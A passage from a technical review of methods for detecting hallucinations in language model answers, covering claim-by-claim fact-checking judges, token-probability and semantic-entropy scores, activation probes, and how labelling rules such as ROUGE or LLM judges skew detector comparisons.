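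The prompt can also include examples. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* presents FaithJudge, an LLM judge that draws its examples from a pool of hallucinations labelled by people. The company Vectara has ranked models by hallucination rate since 2023 using its own trained detector. It developed FaithJudge because existing detectors had limitations.

A judge without a source has to rely on what it learned in training, and it can hallucinate too. This is why Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, consider such judges inadequate for long factual answers. Developers can give the judge search results instead, but a long answer may contain dozens of facts, too many for a single search to cover.

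### Splitting an answer into claims

The usual solution is to check each fact separately. In the procedure that *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes, a language model splits each sentence into claims, a search program finds passages for each claim, and a second model labels each claim as supported or not. The pipeline then combines the labels into a result for the whole answer.

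FActScore (2023), an early detector of this kind, checked biographies written by models against Wikipedia. A biography of 110 to 150 words contained 26 to 41 claims, so comparing each claim with five passages took 130 to 205 checks. SAFE (2024) used Google instead. For each claim, a model wrote five search queries one at a time, reading the results of each before writing the next, and then decided whether the results supported the claim.

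Splitting an answer into claims seems to introduce few errors. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, and three claims were missing. Splitting may also be unnecessary for some detectors. MiniCheck matched GPT-4's accuracy when scoring whole sentences, because its developers had trained it to check every fact in a sentence at once.

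SAFE's choice of evidence causes more trouble. Its search service returns only snippets, the short extracts shown on a results page. Fan and colleagues describe a case in which a model claimed that leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, could contribute to a certain rare particle decay, and cited a 2016 review article. The article does discuss this, but the snippets showed only that it was a general review of leptoquarks, so SAFE marked the claim as unsupported. SAFE can also make the opposite error if an ambiguous phrase in a snippet appears to confirm a false claim.

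Snippets are least useful for specialised claims, because the evidence is often in a table, a footnote or the middle of a long paper. A prevention method that made answers more detailed and technical could therefore increase the share of claims SAFE flags without adding any false statements.

### The HalluHard judge

Fan and colleagues designed a judge that reads the full text of sources. It is part of HalluHard, a test in which models hold conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, and must cite sources for their factual claims on the first three subjects. One such claim concerned SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. Citing the 2024 paper that introduced it, the answer stated that the questions cover diverse topics and "time-sensitive knowledge". The judge checks a claim like this in five steps:

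1. **Extraction.** A language model picks out statements that attribute something to a cited source. It keeps the statement about SimpleQA, but it would skip a paper that the answer only listed.
2. **Search planning.** A model writes a search query and receives five results. It then decides whether the evidence is sufficient or whether to refine the query and search again, up to five times.
3. **Fetching.** In each round, the judge typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF and extracts their full text. For this claim, it needs the text of the SimpleQA paper.
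4. **Selecting passages.** The judge divides the text into blocks and keeps those closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
5. **Verdicts.** A model decides separately whether the reference exists as cited and whether the source supports the claim. If it can't decide, the claim goes to another model that can search the web freely.

The SimpleQA claim cited a real paper with the correct details, but its content was wrong because the paper requires questions whose answers "should not change over time". A claim counts as hallucinated if either its reference or its content is wrong. Looking up the reference alone would not have caught this error.

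To check the judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims from 10 answers, all to research questions. They then compared three automatic judges with the labels the students agreed on:

| Comparison | Agreement on whether the reference exists | Agreement on whether the source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
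| HalluHard judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The HalluHard judge came closest to the students' judgments on whether the source supports the claim. But it led SAFE by six or seven claims and the OpenAI model by three or four. With about 120 claims, the 87.9 per cent figure has a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, and probably more, because claims from the same answer tend to resemble each other. Full text seems to help, since missing context explained about half of the cases that the HalluHard judge got right and SAFE got wrong.

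The agreement figures also combine misses and false positives, so a tester can't get the judge's sensitivity or specificity from them, or use them to correct a measured hallucination rate. In some models' answers to these research questions, about three-quarters of the claims lacked support. A judge that rejected every claim in such answers would agree with the students about 75 per cent of the time, but its specificity would be zero.

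In a second check, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94 per cent of the verdicts on references and 86 per cent of those on content. This is weaker evidence than independent labelling, because a reviewer who sees the judge's verdict first may be inclined to accept it.

The judge wrongly rejected some answers and wrongly accepted others. It rejected a citation of a real physics article because it gave the last page as 644 instead of 645. It also rejected a summary of a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck because the answer added sample questions for teachers that were not in the book. In a trademark case, it accepted a general rule about puns that the human reviewer could not find in the court's opinion. The two students disagreed with each other in similar ways about how closely a claim had to match its source, so part of the error comes from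 a standard that people apply differently.

The searches for the 10 answers cost about $0.11, and most of the remaining cost was for GPT-5-mini, the model that does the judging. Overall, the judge cost about a third as much as OpenAI's web search and took about as long, while the students needed around ten hours. Developers can also make such pipelines much faster by running steps in parallel. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did this with VeriScore, a successor to SAFE, and cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

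### Gaps in the evidence and in the claims

These detectors work best on answers that contradict a text the tester has supplied, and on invented references when the database is nearly complete. They are less reliable when the evidence is hard to find or access. The HalluHard judge, for example, rejected a citation to a real appeals court case, *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, because its searches did not confirm the volume and page numbers. False legal claims can also pass, because the judge is instructed not to record a hallucination when a website blocks access to the source, as a paywall does.

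These detectors can also miss errors that come from the source. MiniCheck accepts a statement if at least one document supports it, so a false statement passes if any document repeats it. A pipeline that searches the web has the same weakness when a mistake has spread from one site to others.

Claim-splitting pipelines also don't measure what an answer leaves out. They mostly measure the share of claims that are supported, because it is hard to list all the facts a good answer should contain. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out that an answer consisting of one correct fact gets the same perfect score as an answer consisting of fifty.

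The HalluHard judge also skips claims without a citation, so it never counts a false statement that has none. If a prevention method led a model to stop citing sources for its doubtful claims, the measured hallucination rate could fall even though the model still made them. The judge's extractor rarely misses the claims it is meant to collect. In the check on research questions, it found 128 claims, including three that both students had overlooked, and missed none that the students had found.

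## Detectors that read the model's uncertainty or internal activity

Some detectors need no outside evidence, so a tester can use them when no reference text exists or finding one would take too long. They rely on the probabilities the model assigns to its words, differences between its answers to the same question, or its activations.

### Token probability and perplexity

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one, usually with some randomness. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives two unfinished sentences as an example. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model probably gives "footballer" a high probability, because Messi appears often in its training data. After "John Smith is a", it may spread the probability over many professions, and whichever it picks is likely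 to be wrong.

The simplest score is the average of −ln p over the tokens of an answer, where p is the probability the model gave each token. Averaging stops long answers from looking suspect merely because they have more tokens. Perplexity is *e* raised to this average. It is 1 if every token had a probability of 1, and 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5.

An answer whose four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1 has a perplexity of 1.98, almost the same as an answer whose four tokens all have a probability of 0.5. But the first answer has one low-probability token, and if that token is a year, it may be the only error. Manakul and colleagues therefore also score a sentence by its least likely token. Another version uses the entropy at each position, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible tokens.

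These scores take almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. Their main weakness is that they mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. For example, a model can put nearly all its probability on answers that name Paris as the capital of France, but split that probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris".

### Agreement among repeated answers

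Manakul and colleagues built SelfCheckGPT, a detector that uses only the text of the model's answers. The tester asks the same question 20 more times and checks whether the new answers support each sentence of the first answer. If the model has learned a fact, most answers should contain it, while invented details should differ between answers.

Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of making the comparison, including an entailment model and an LLM judge. They prompt the judge to answer whether each new answer supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If 14 of the 20 answers don't support a sentence about someone's birthplace and the other 6 do, the sentence scores 0.7. A true detail that most of the new answers leave out also scores badly, because those answers don't support it.

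The test passages were 238 articles that GPT-3 wrote in the style of Wikipedia, with about eight sentences each. Checking one article therefore required generating 20 more articles and making about 160 comparisons.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned agreement into a single number for each question. Their method has three steps:

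1. **Sample.** The model answers the same question several times, ten in their main tests, with randomness switched on.
2. **Group by meaning.** Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. An LLM decides this, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go together.
3. **Compute the entropy.** If p is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all groups.

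Suppose a tester asks a model ten times when a bridge opened. Five answers give 1932, three give 1934 and two give 1937. The semantic entropy is:

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different dates would give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples, and ten answers with the same date would give 0. If the bridge opened in 1930 but all ten answers give 1932, the entropy is still 0 and the detector misses the error.

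The score also applies to the question as a whole, not to each answer. If 1932 is the right date in the first case, the five correct answers get the same score as the five wrong ones.

This calculation uses the discrete version of semantic entropy, which needs only text. The standard version weights each answer by its token probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed similarly. In their tests of six models on five sets of questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy score that ignored meaning.

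The grouping step can go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The grouping treated these as different meanings, so the question's entropy was high even though the answers agreed.

Long answers need more steps, because two biographies of the same person may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the entropy over each claim's questions.

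### How a probe works

For each token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, called activations, that is often several thousand long. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the token is part of a hallucination.

To train probes for long answers, Obeso and colleagues collected answers likely to contain invented details. They used a set of 2,280 factual prompts and a new set about ten times as large, which asked about specialist topics, famous people, citations and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, then marked the names, dates, citations and similar items in each answer and labelled each item as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated and gave every token in an item that item's label.

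The probe learned to predict these labels from the activations in a layer near the end of the model. A marked item is often longer than the error (in "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong), so training began by scoring every token and gradually shifted to the highest-scoring token in each item. The finished probe gives a probability for every token as the model writes it, and an item's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

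Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version with adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the model. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B, with the AUROC first, then the percentage of hallucinated items that the detector caught when it wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the sound ones.

| Test questions | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
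| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 (30%) | 0.71 (39%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.90 (72%) |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.64 (24%) | 0.60 (26%) | 0.87 (65%) | 0.91 (71%) |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 (50%) | 0.81 (55%) | 0.95 (86%) | 0.98 (95%) |

The probes' lead was largest on long answers. HealthBench is the more demanding test because none of its prompts were in the training data. Claude's labels limit how much these figures can show. A person who independently labelled 50 items agreed with Claude on 84 per cent of them.

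Even the stronger probe missed more than a quarter of the hallucinated items in long answers. Obeso and colleagues also used probes to make models abstain on SimpleQA questions, but when this reduced hallucinations meaningfully, the models lost about half of their correct answers. The researchers consider the probes too unreliable for practical use. The probes mainly detect invented items, so they may also miss a sentence that falsely connects real people and places.

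The adapters can change what the model writes, which complicates testing a prevention method. Obeso and colleagues found that some versions expressed uncertainty more often. Penalising changes to the model's output during training nearly removed the effect on Llama-3.1-8B and left the AUROC at 0.89. A linear probe only reads the activations, so it doesn't change the output.

### Transfer to other topics and models

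A probe learns from examples, so it may fail on text that differs from them. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers did almost as well on trivia as probes trained on trivia, but probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes for *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* and found larger drops in performance. On their scale, 0 is guessing and 1 is the best possible ranking of answers. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the most robust probes scored 0.63 when its training and test questions came from the same dataset. It scored 0.46 after training on a range of other datasets and 0.32 after training on a single dataset for a different task. The probability the model assigned to its whole answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57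 in all three cases. On long answers, the same probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12, although the drop was smaller when an LLM judge graded the answers.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports a similar drop for classifiers that read selected neurons. Their AUROC, averaged over five models, was 0.78 on the subject they were trained on and 0.56 on other subjects. Classifiers transferred fairly well between law and science, with an AUROC of about 0.7, but those trained on computer code were close to guessing on other subjects.

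The reason may be that models encode errors differently in different subjects. A linear probe defines a direction among the model's activations, and answers further along that direction are more suspect. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), the directions learned from different datasets were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.154, where 1 means the same direction. Stacey and colleagues found that probes still worked when a new one was trained on each dataset, so the information was present but in a different form. A tester should therefore train and check a probe on questions like those in the planned test.

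A probe trained on one model's activations can be applied to another model's activations, or it can stay on the first model while that model reads the second model's answers. *CHORD* (2026) tested the first method on versions of Llama, Qwen and Ministral with about 8 billion parameters, and accuracy fell to almost random. Obeso and colleagues tested the second, and the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the first model's own answers.

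The second arrangement suits a test of prevention. Training a model to hallucinate less may change its activations, but a fixed model and probe can read its answers from before and after training. The probe's error rates could still differ between the two sets of answers. All of Obeso and colleagues' probes did better on answers from smaller models than on answers from larger ones, possibly because larger models state true facts that the smaller model reading them has not learned.

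### Access, cost and closed models

The methods differ in what a tester must have and in how much computing they need.

| Method | Needed from the model | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity and other token scores | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text only | 20 more answers and a set of comparisons for each sentence |
| Semantic entropy | Text only, or token probabilities for the standard version | About ten answers and comparisons between them |
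| Probe on the model itself | Activations | Almost none after training |
| Probe on a second model | Text only | One reading by the second model |

Comparing a model with and without a prevention method on 1,000 questions takes about 20,000 answers with semantic entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces the compute needed by using a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from the activations for a single token, though this is somewhat less accurate than sampling. Ordinary probes also need little enough compute that Prasad and colleagues could use them as training rewards, but someone must first pay for labelled answers to train the probes.

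A company can use any of these methods on its own model, but outsiders can use only those that work with what the company's interface returns. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the interfaces for OpenAI's reasoning models, Anthropic's models and Google's Gemini 3 series return no activations, so outsiders cannot use a probe on the models themselves.

Token probabilities have also become harder to get. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro return them, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and all Claude models do not return them. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a request for token probabilities from OpenAI's Astra model returned an error.

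For many recent closed models, outsiders have to sample repeated answers or use a second model. *Grounding Probes* (2026) checks faithfulness with probes on a second, "observer" model that reads the text. When researchers trained the probes on one collection of answers and tested them on another, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on responses from seven language models to estimate whether a response is correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new responses from the same seven models. A version with 0.8 billion parameters did as well as the largest version.

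### Errors that a model repeats

Token probabilities and repeated samples measure a model's uncertainty, not whether its answer is true. If the training data contain a common misconception, the model may repeat it in every sample and assign it high probability. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call "confabulations". Kim and colleagues, however, use that word for errors that never vary.

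In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 random samples all had the same wrong meaning. They tested detectors on self-consistent errors and on errors where the answers varied, mixing each set with an equal number of correct answers.

Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied across samples. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, no better than guessing and often worse. It can fall below 0.5 because a repeated error always has an entropy of about 0, while some correct answers vary and have higher entropy. Probes trained on the same kind of question dropped less, from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86. A probe learns from labels of right and wrong answers, so it can pick up signs of error other than uncertainty.

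Self-consistent errors may also make up a larger share of errors as models improve. Tan and colleagues found that, on science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

This could distort a comparison between two models. Suppose that in 100 answers, the first model makes 30 varying errors and 10 repeated ones, and the second makes 10 of each. A detector that catches 80 per cent of varying errors and no repeated ones would flag 24 hallucinations from the first model and 8 from the second. The number flagged falls by two-thirds, although the true number falls by half.

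Estimates of how often models repeat the same error depend heavily on the questions. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, repeatedly sampled models' answers to questions from seven datasets. Among questions with hallucinated answers, the share whose samples all fell into one meaning group, giving a semantic entropy of 0, ranged from 39 per cent for ambiguous general questions to 99 per cent for summaries of invented financial texts.

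These shares probably overestimate repeated errors, because Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) instead of testing whether the answers entailed each other. Two summaries that differ only in a name or a figure could therefore end up in the same group. But a tester who used this grouping would still miss the errors. On GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 on the seven datasets.

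In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) compared how well detectors separate right answers from wrong ones and consistent answers from inconsistent ones. They gave 16 older open models multiple-choice questions in several formats or wordings to see whether the answers stayed the same, and tested four detectors, including perplexity and a version of SelfCheckGPT, on three benchmarks. Average detector scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 detector-benchmark combinations, but between right and wrong answers in only 6. None of the detectors clearly separated right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about popular misconceptions, where most errors were consistent. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, many more answers changed with the format of the question.

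A prevention method can change this mix of errors. When Ganesh and colleagues added retrieval, the models made fewer errors overall, but they now gave varying answers to many questions that they had consistently got wrong, because different wordings of a question fetched different documents. A detector based on uncertainty would probably catch these errors more often than before, and so understate the benefit of retrieval.

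A model can also be uncertain when its answers are correct. One question in Pawar and colleagues' tests asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial. The number depends on the jurisdiction, and the benchmark accepts 6, 7, 12 and 15, so a model that varies between these answers has high entropy without being wrong. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that sampling-based methods work best on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 when missing knowledge is the only source of uncertainty. When other sources were present, one method's score on GPT-5.4 fell from 0.73 to 0.37, on a scale like Stacey and colleagues'.

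*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to reply "I don't know" may do so with very low entropy, just as it states a fact it has learned, so a score based on token entropy can't separate the two. Kim and colleagues' detectors, by contrast, gave expressions of doubt high suspicion scores. Because detectors can treat abstentions differently, it is safer to identify abstentions first and score only the remaining answers.

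### Combining methods

Researchers have tried to catch repeated errors by adding a signal that doesn't depend on disagreement between answers. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, combined semantic entropy with a probe trained to predict whether an answer would be correct. With Qwen3-4B, many right and wrong trivia answers had entropy close to 0, but the probe gave them different scores. On trivia, semantic entropy detected errors better for two of the four models, the probe did better for Qwen, and the two methods tied on the fourth.

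The combination generally did better than entropy alone, though not always on the hardest medical questions. It also helped systems that can abstain stay within a chosen error rate. When Phillips and colleagues set Ministral-8B's abstention threshold using entropy alone, its actual error rate on biomedical questions stayed well above strict targets. They tested only short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

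Pawar and colleagues combined semantic entropy with token probabilities, which outsiders can use where the interface returns them. The combination was best or joint best in 11 of 26 model-dataset pairs, and within 0.05 AUROC of the best method in 20. Training it requires labelled answers to similar questions. Token probabilities also missed some of the errors that semantic entropy missed. When all the sampled answers had the same meaning, 21 to 56 per cent of hallucinations, depending on the dataset, had less token uncertainty than the typical non-hallucinated answer. On GPT-5.4, the best of the 13 methods for each dataset had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.81.

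Tan and colleagues added a second model because different models often repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. They had the second model read the first model's answer, then combined the scores from probes on both models. This raised the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87.

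Much of the gain may come from what the second model has learned. When Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best weighting gave zero weight to the smaller model's activations. But a second model can share the first one's errors, especially if the two are closely related. *HalluScore* (2026) reports that many models hallucinate on the same hard questions, with an overlap of 62 per cent between Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet and 66 per cent between two DeepSeek models. Tan and colleagues' results suggest choosing a larger model from a different family.

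## Labelling the answers on which detectors are tested

An AUROC measures how well a detector's scores match a set of labels. The same detector can get a different AUROC if the labels change, so the result is only as reliable as the method used to label the answers.

To test a detector, researchers usually have a model answer questions that come with short reference answers, such as those in TriviaQA. A rule or an LLM judge then compares each answer with its reference and labels it as sound or hallucinated. The detector has to separate the two groups without seeing the references.

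### Labels from word overlap

Many papers on detectors label answers with ROUGE-L, a score developed for grading summaries. It is based on the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score, an F1, is twice the length of that series divided by the total number of words in the two texts. According to Valjakka and colleagues, some papers count an answer as correct if it scores above 0.3, and others require 0.5.

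Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) give three examples in *The Illusion of Progress* of how this rule can fail. With a threshold of 0.3, all three answers get the wrong label:

| Question | Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 0.15 | Hallucinated |
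| What is one element a topographic map shows? | Relief | Elevation | 0 | Hallucinated |
| How many episodes of *Grey's Anatomy* season 14? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | Sound |

The first kind of failure is the most common. If the reference is a single word, a correct answer of six or more words always scores below 0.3.

This can make a model look far worse than it is. Janiak and colleagues had Mistral-7B, a small open model, answer NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. ROUGE labelled 7.8 per cent of its answers correct, while GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, labelled 39.0 per cent correct. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, the ROUGE figure rose to 20.9 per cent and the judge's figure fell slightly to 35.8 per cent. The examples had mainly changed the format of the answers, but a tester who relied on ROUGE would have concluded that they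 made the model much more accurate.

### How the labels change the ranking of detectors

Janiak and colleagues then tested the same detectors on the same answers with both sets of labels. The table gives some of the AUROC figures for Mistral on NQ-Open, without the five examples. EigenScore and effective rank both measure how varied the model's activations are.

| Detector | ROUGE labels | LLM judge's labels |
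|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

With the ROUGE labels, the best detector was the length of the answer. Semantic entropy ranked last in this table with those labels but first with the judge's labels.

Janiak and colleagues report a 45.9 per cent drop in AUROC for perplexity, but they divided the difference by the lower figure. The AUROC fell by 0.268, or 31 per cent of its original value. Other results changed less or improved. For Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity scored about 0.70 on NQ-Open with either set of labels, and on TriviaQA it scored higher with the judge's labels (0.789) than with ROUGE's (0.733).

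To see which labels were more accurate, three people checked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. ROUGE and the judge each caught about 96 per cent of the hallucinations, but 74 per cent of the answers the judge flagged were hallucinations, compared with 40 per cent of those ROUGE flagged. Janiak and colleagues deliberately included answers on which the two disagreed, so these figures don't show how often either is wrong on ordinary answers. Their table and abstract show that ROUGE has low precision and misses few hallucinations, as does the *Pride and Prejudice* example, but at one point they write the opposite.

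### Random errors and shared biases

Wrong labels don't always change which detector comes first. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for labels that are wrong at random. If p is the share of labels that are wrong, and the two groups of answers are equal in size, then:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

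With 10 per cent of the labels wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.74 and one with 0.70 would score 0.66. The errors lower both scores but don't change which detector ranks higher.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ranking of detectors can change when the labelling rule and a detector share a bias. Its main example is length. One simple detector multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and flags the answer if the result is low, so it tends to flag long answers. ROUGE also tends to label long answers as hallucinated, so the detector's score rises when it matches ROUGE's incorrect labels.

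Janiak and colleagues showed the effect of length by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information. On NQ-Open, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four.

Other biases could also make detectors look better than they are. An LLM judge and an LLM-based detector may make the same mistakes, and *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that LLM-made labels do inflate the scores of such detectors.

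A researcher could also make a method look better, knowingly or not, by choosing a labelling rule that favours it. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 methods, using the average over several LLM judges as their standard. Perplexity ranked among the top three in 12.5 per cent of their tests. When they instead used the labelling rule that suited perplexity best, the figure rose to 44.4 per cent.

### Length and refusals

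Length might still be a real sign of error, since a model inventing an answer may write more, but the evidence is mixed. Janiak and colleagues also tested length with the judge's labels, using the prompt with five examples and averaging over three sets of questions. For Mistral, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713, close to semantic entropy (0.732) and well above perplexity (0.635). For Llama, the variation in length among the samples scored 0.751, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy. Santilli and colleagues, however, tested eight detection methods on four models and four datasets, and found that answer length ranked last with LLM judges' labels.

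Refusals may explain part of the difference. Janiak and colleagues count a refusal as a hallucination. When Llama had the five examples, it refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, and these refusals made up about 27 per cent of the answers labelled as hallucinated. A refusal saying that the model lacks the information is much longer than a one-word answer, so it would be easy to detect by length. Refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral refused only 117 of the same questions.

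*CHORD* uses the opposite rule and groups refusals with correct answers, which fits the usual meaning of hallucination better. The choice of rule can also affect which detector scores best. Kim and colleagues tested detectors that gave their highest suspicion scores to expressions of doubt. Detectors like these would score better under a rule that groups refusals with wrong answers than under *CHORD*'s rule.

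### Support in the reference or truth

LLM judges seem to give better labels than word overlap. In Santilli and colleagues' study, four people labelled each of 450 answers, and the LLM judges agreed with them more closely than most other rules did. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six sets of automatic measures on output from 37 models and found that GPT-4 evaluation gave the best results overall.

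A judge still needs a criterion. Valjakka and colleagues also write their rules for faithfulness and factual correctness as formulas, in which 1 means hallucinated and 0 means sound:

- Faithfulness: y_faith(a, R) = 1 if the answer a contains a claim c such that R ⊭ c.
- Factual correctness: y_fact(a, R) = 1 if a contains a claim c such that R ⊨ ¬c, or such that c is verifiable and not true.

R is the set of reference answers. R ⊭ c means the reference does not support the claim, and R ⊨ ¬c means it contradicts the claim. The *Pride and Prejudice* answer in the first table is hallucinated under the first formula but not under the second, because the reference "1813" doesn't mention Jane Austen.

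Most tests of detectors on quiz questions aim to measure factual correctness, but the usual labelling rules measure something closer to faithfulness. Valjakka and colleagues count among these rules the GPT-4 prompt that Farquhar and colleagues used to label sentence-length answers when they tested semantic entropy. GPT-4 judged whether each answer meant the same as the expected one and checked nothing else in it.

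### The test with 900 hand-labelled answers

To see how much this matters, Valjakka and colleagues gave 300 questions to three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and collected 900 answers. Roughly equal numbers of questions came from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA. The HotpotQA questions require combining several facts.

One person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. For each answer, the annotator picked out the specific claims and compared them with the reference. If the reference didn't settle a claim, the annotator looked it up, mainly on Wikipedia or through a web search.

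A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271, or 90.3 per cent. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as many times as before. Here it was about 50 per cent, so κ was about (0.903 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 0.81 (0.808 before rounding). A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

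Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers with different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference did not support. The factual-correctness prompt allowed true details missing from the reference. The table compares the labels from five of the judges with the human labels on Mistral's 300 answers and gives the number of false positives and misses after each κ.

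| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Factual-correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 (144 and 0) | 0.619 (40 and 17) |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.194 (117 and 2) | 0.626 (32 and 24) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 (28 and 18) | 0.706 (24 and 20) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.213 (89 and 28) | 0.428 (34 and 52) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.278 (65 and 43) | 0.218 (2 and 117) |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers (99 per cent), while the human annotator flagged 51 per cent. Because it flagged almost every answer, it agreed with the annotator on 52 per cent of them, which is hardly better than chance (κ = 0.021). A detector tested on GPT-5.4's labels would have only three "sound" answers to tell apart from the rest.

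GPT-5.4 followed the prompt, so these are errors only if the tester wanted to measure truth. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar labels with either prompt, which suggests it was already allowing for true details. A tester can't assume that a more capable judge will interpret an ambiguous criterion as intended.

The improvement came from the change of criterion, not from the second prompt's longer instructions. Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a structured version of each prompt and ran all four with GPT-5-mini on the 900 answers. κ was 0.41 and 0.31 for the two faithfulness prompts, and 0.71 and 0.74 for the two factual-correctness prompts.

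With the second prompt, all seven judges had passed a check on six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true extra detail. Llama-3-8B still did worse on Mistral's answers with that prompt. Passing a few easy examples therefore does not show that a judge will apply a rule to real answers.

### Removing the extra details

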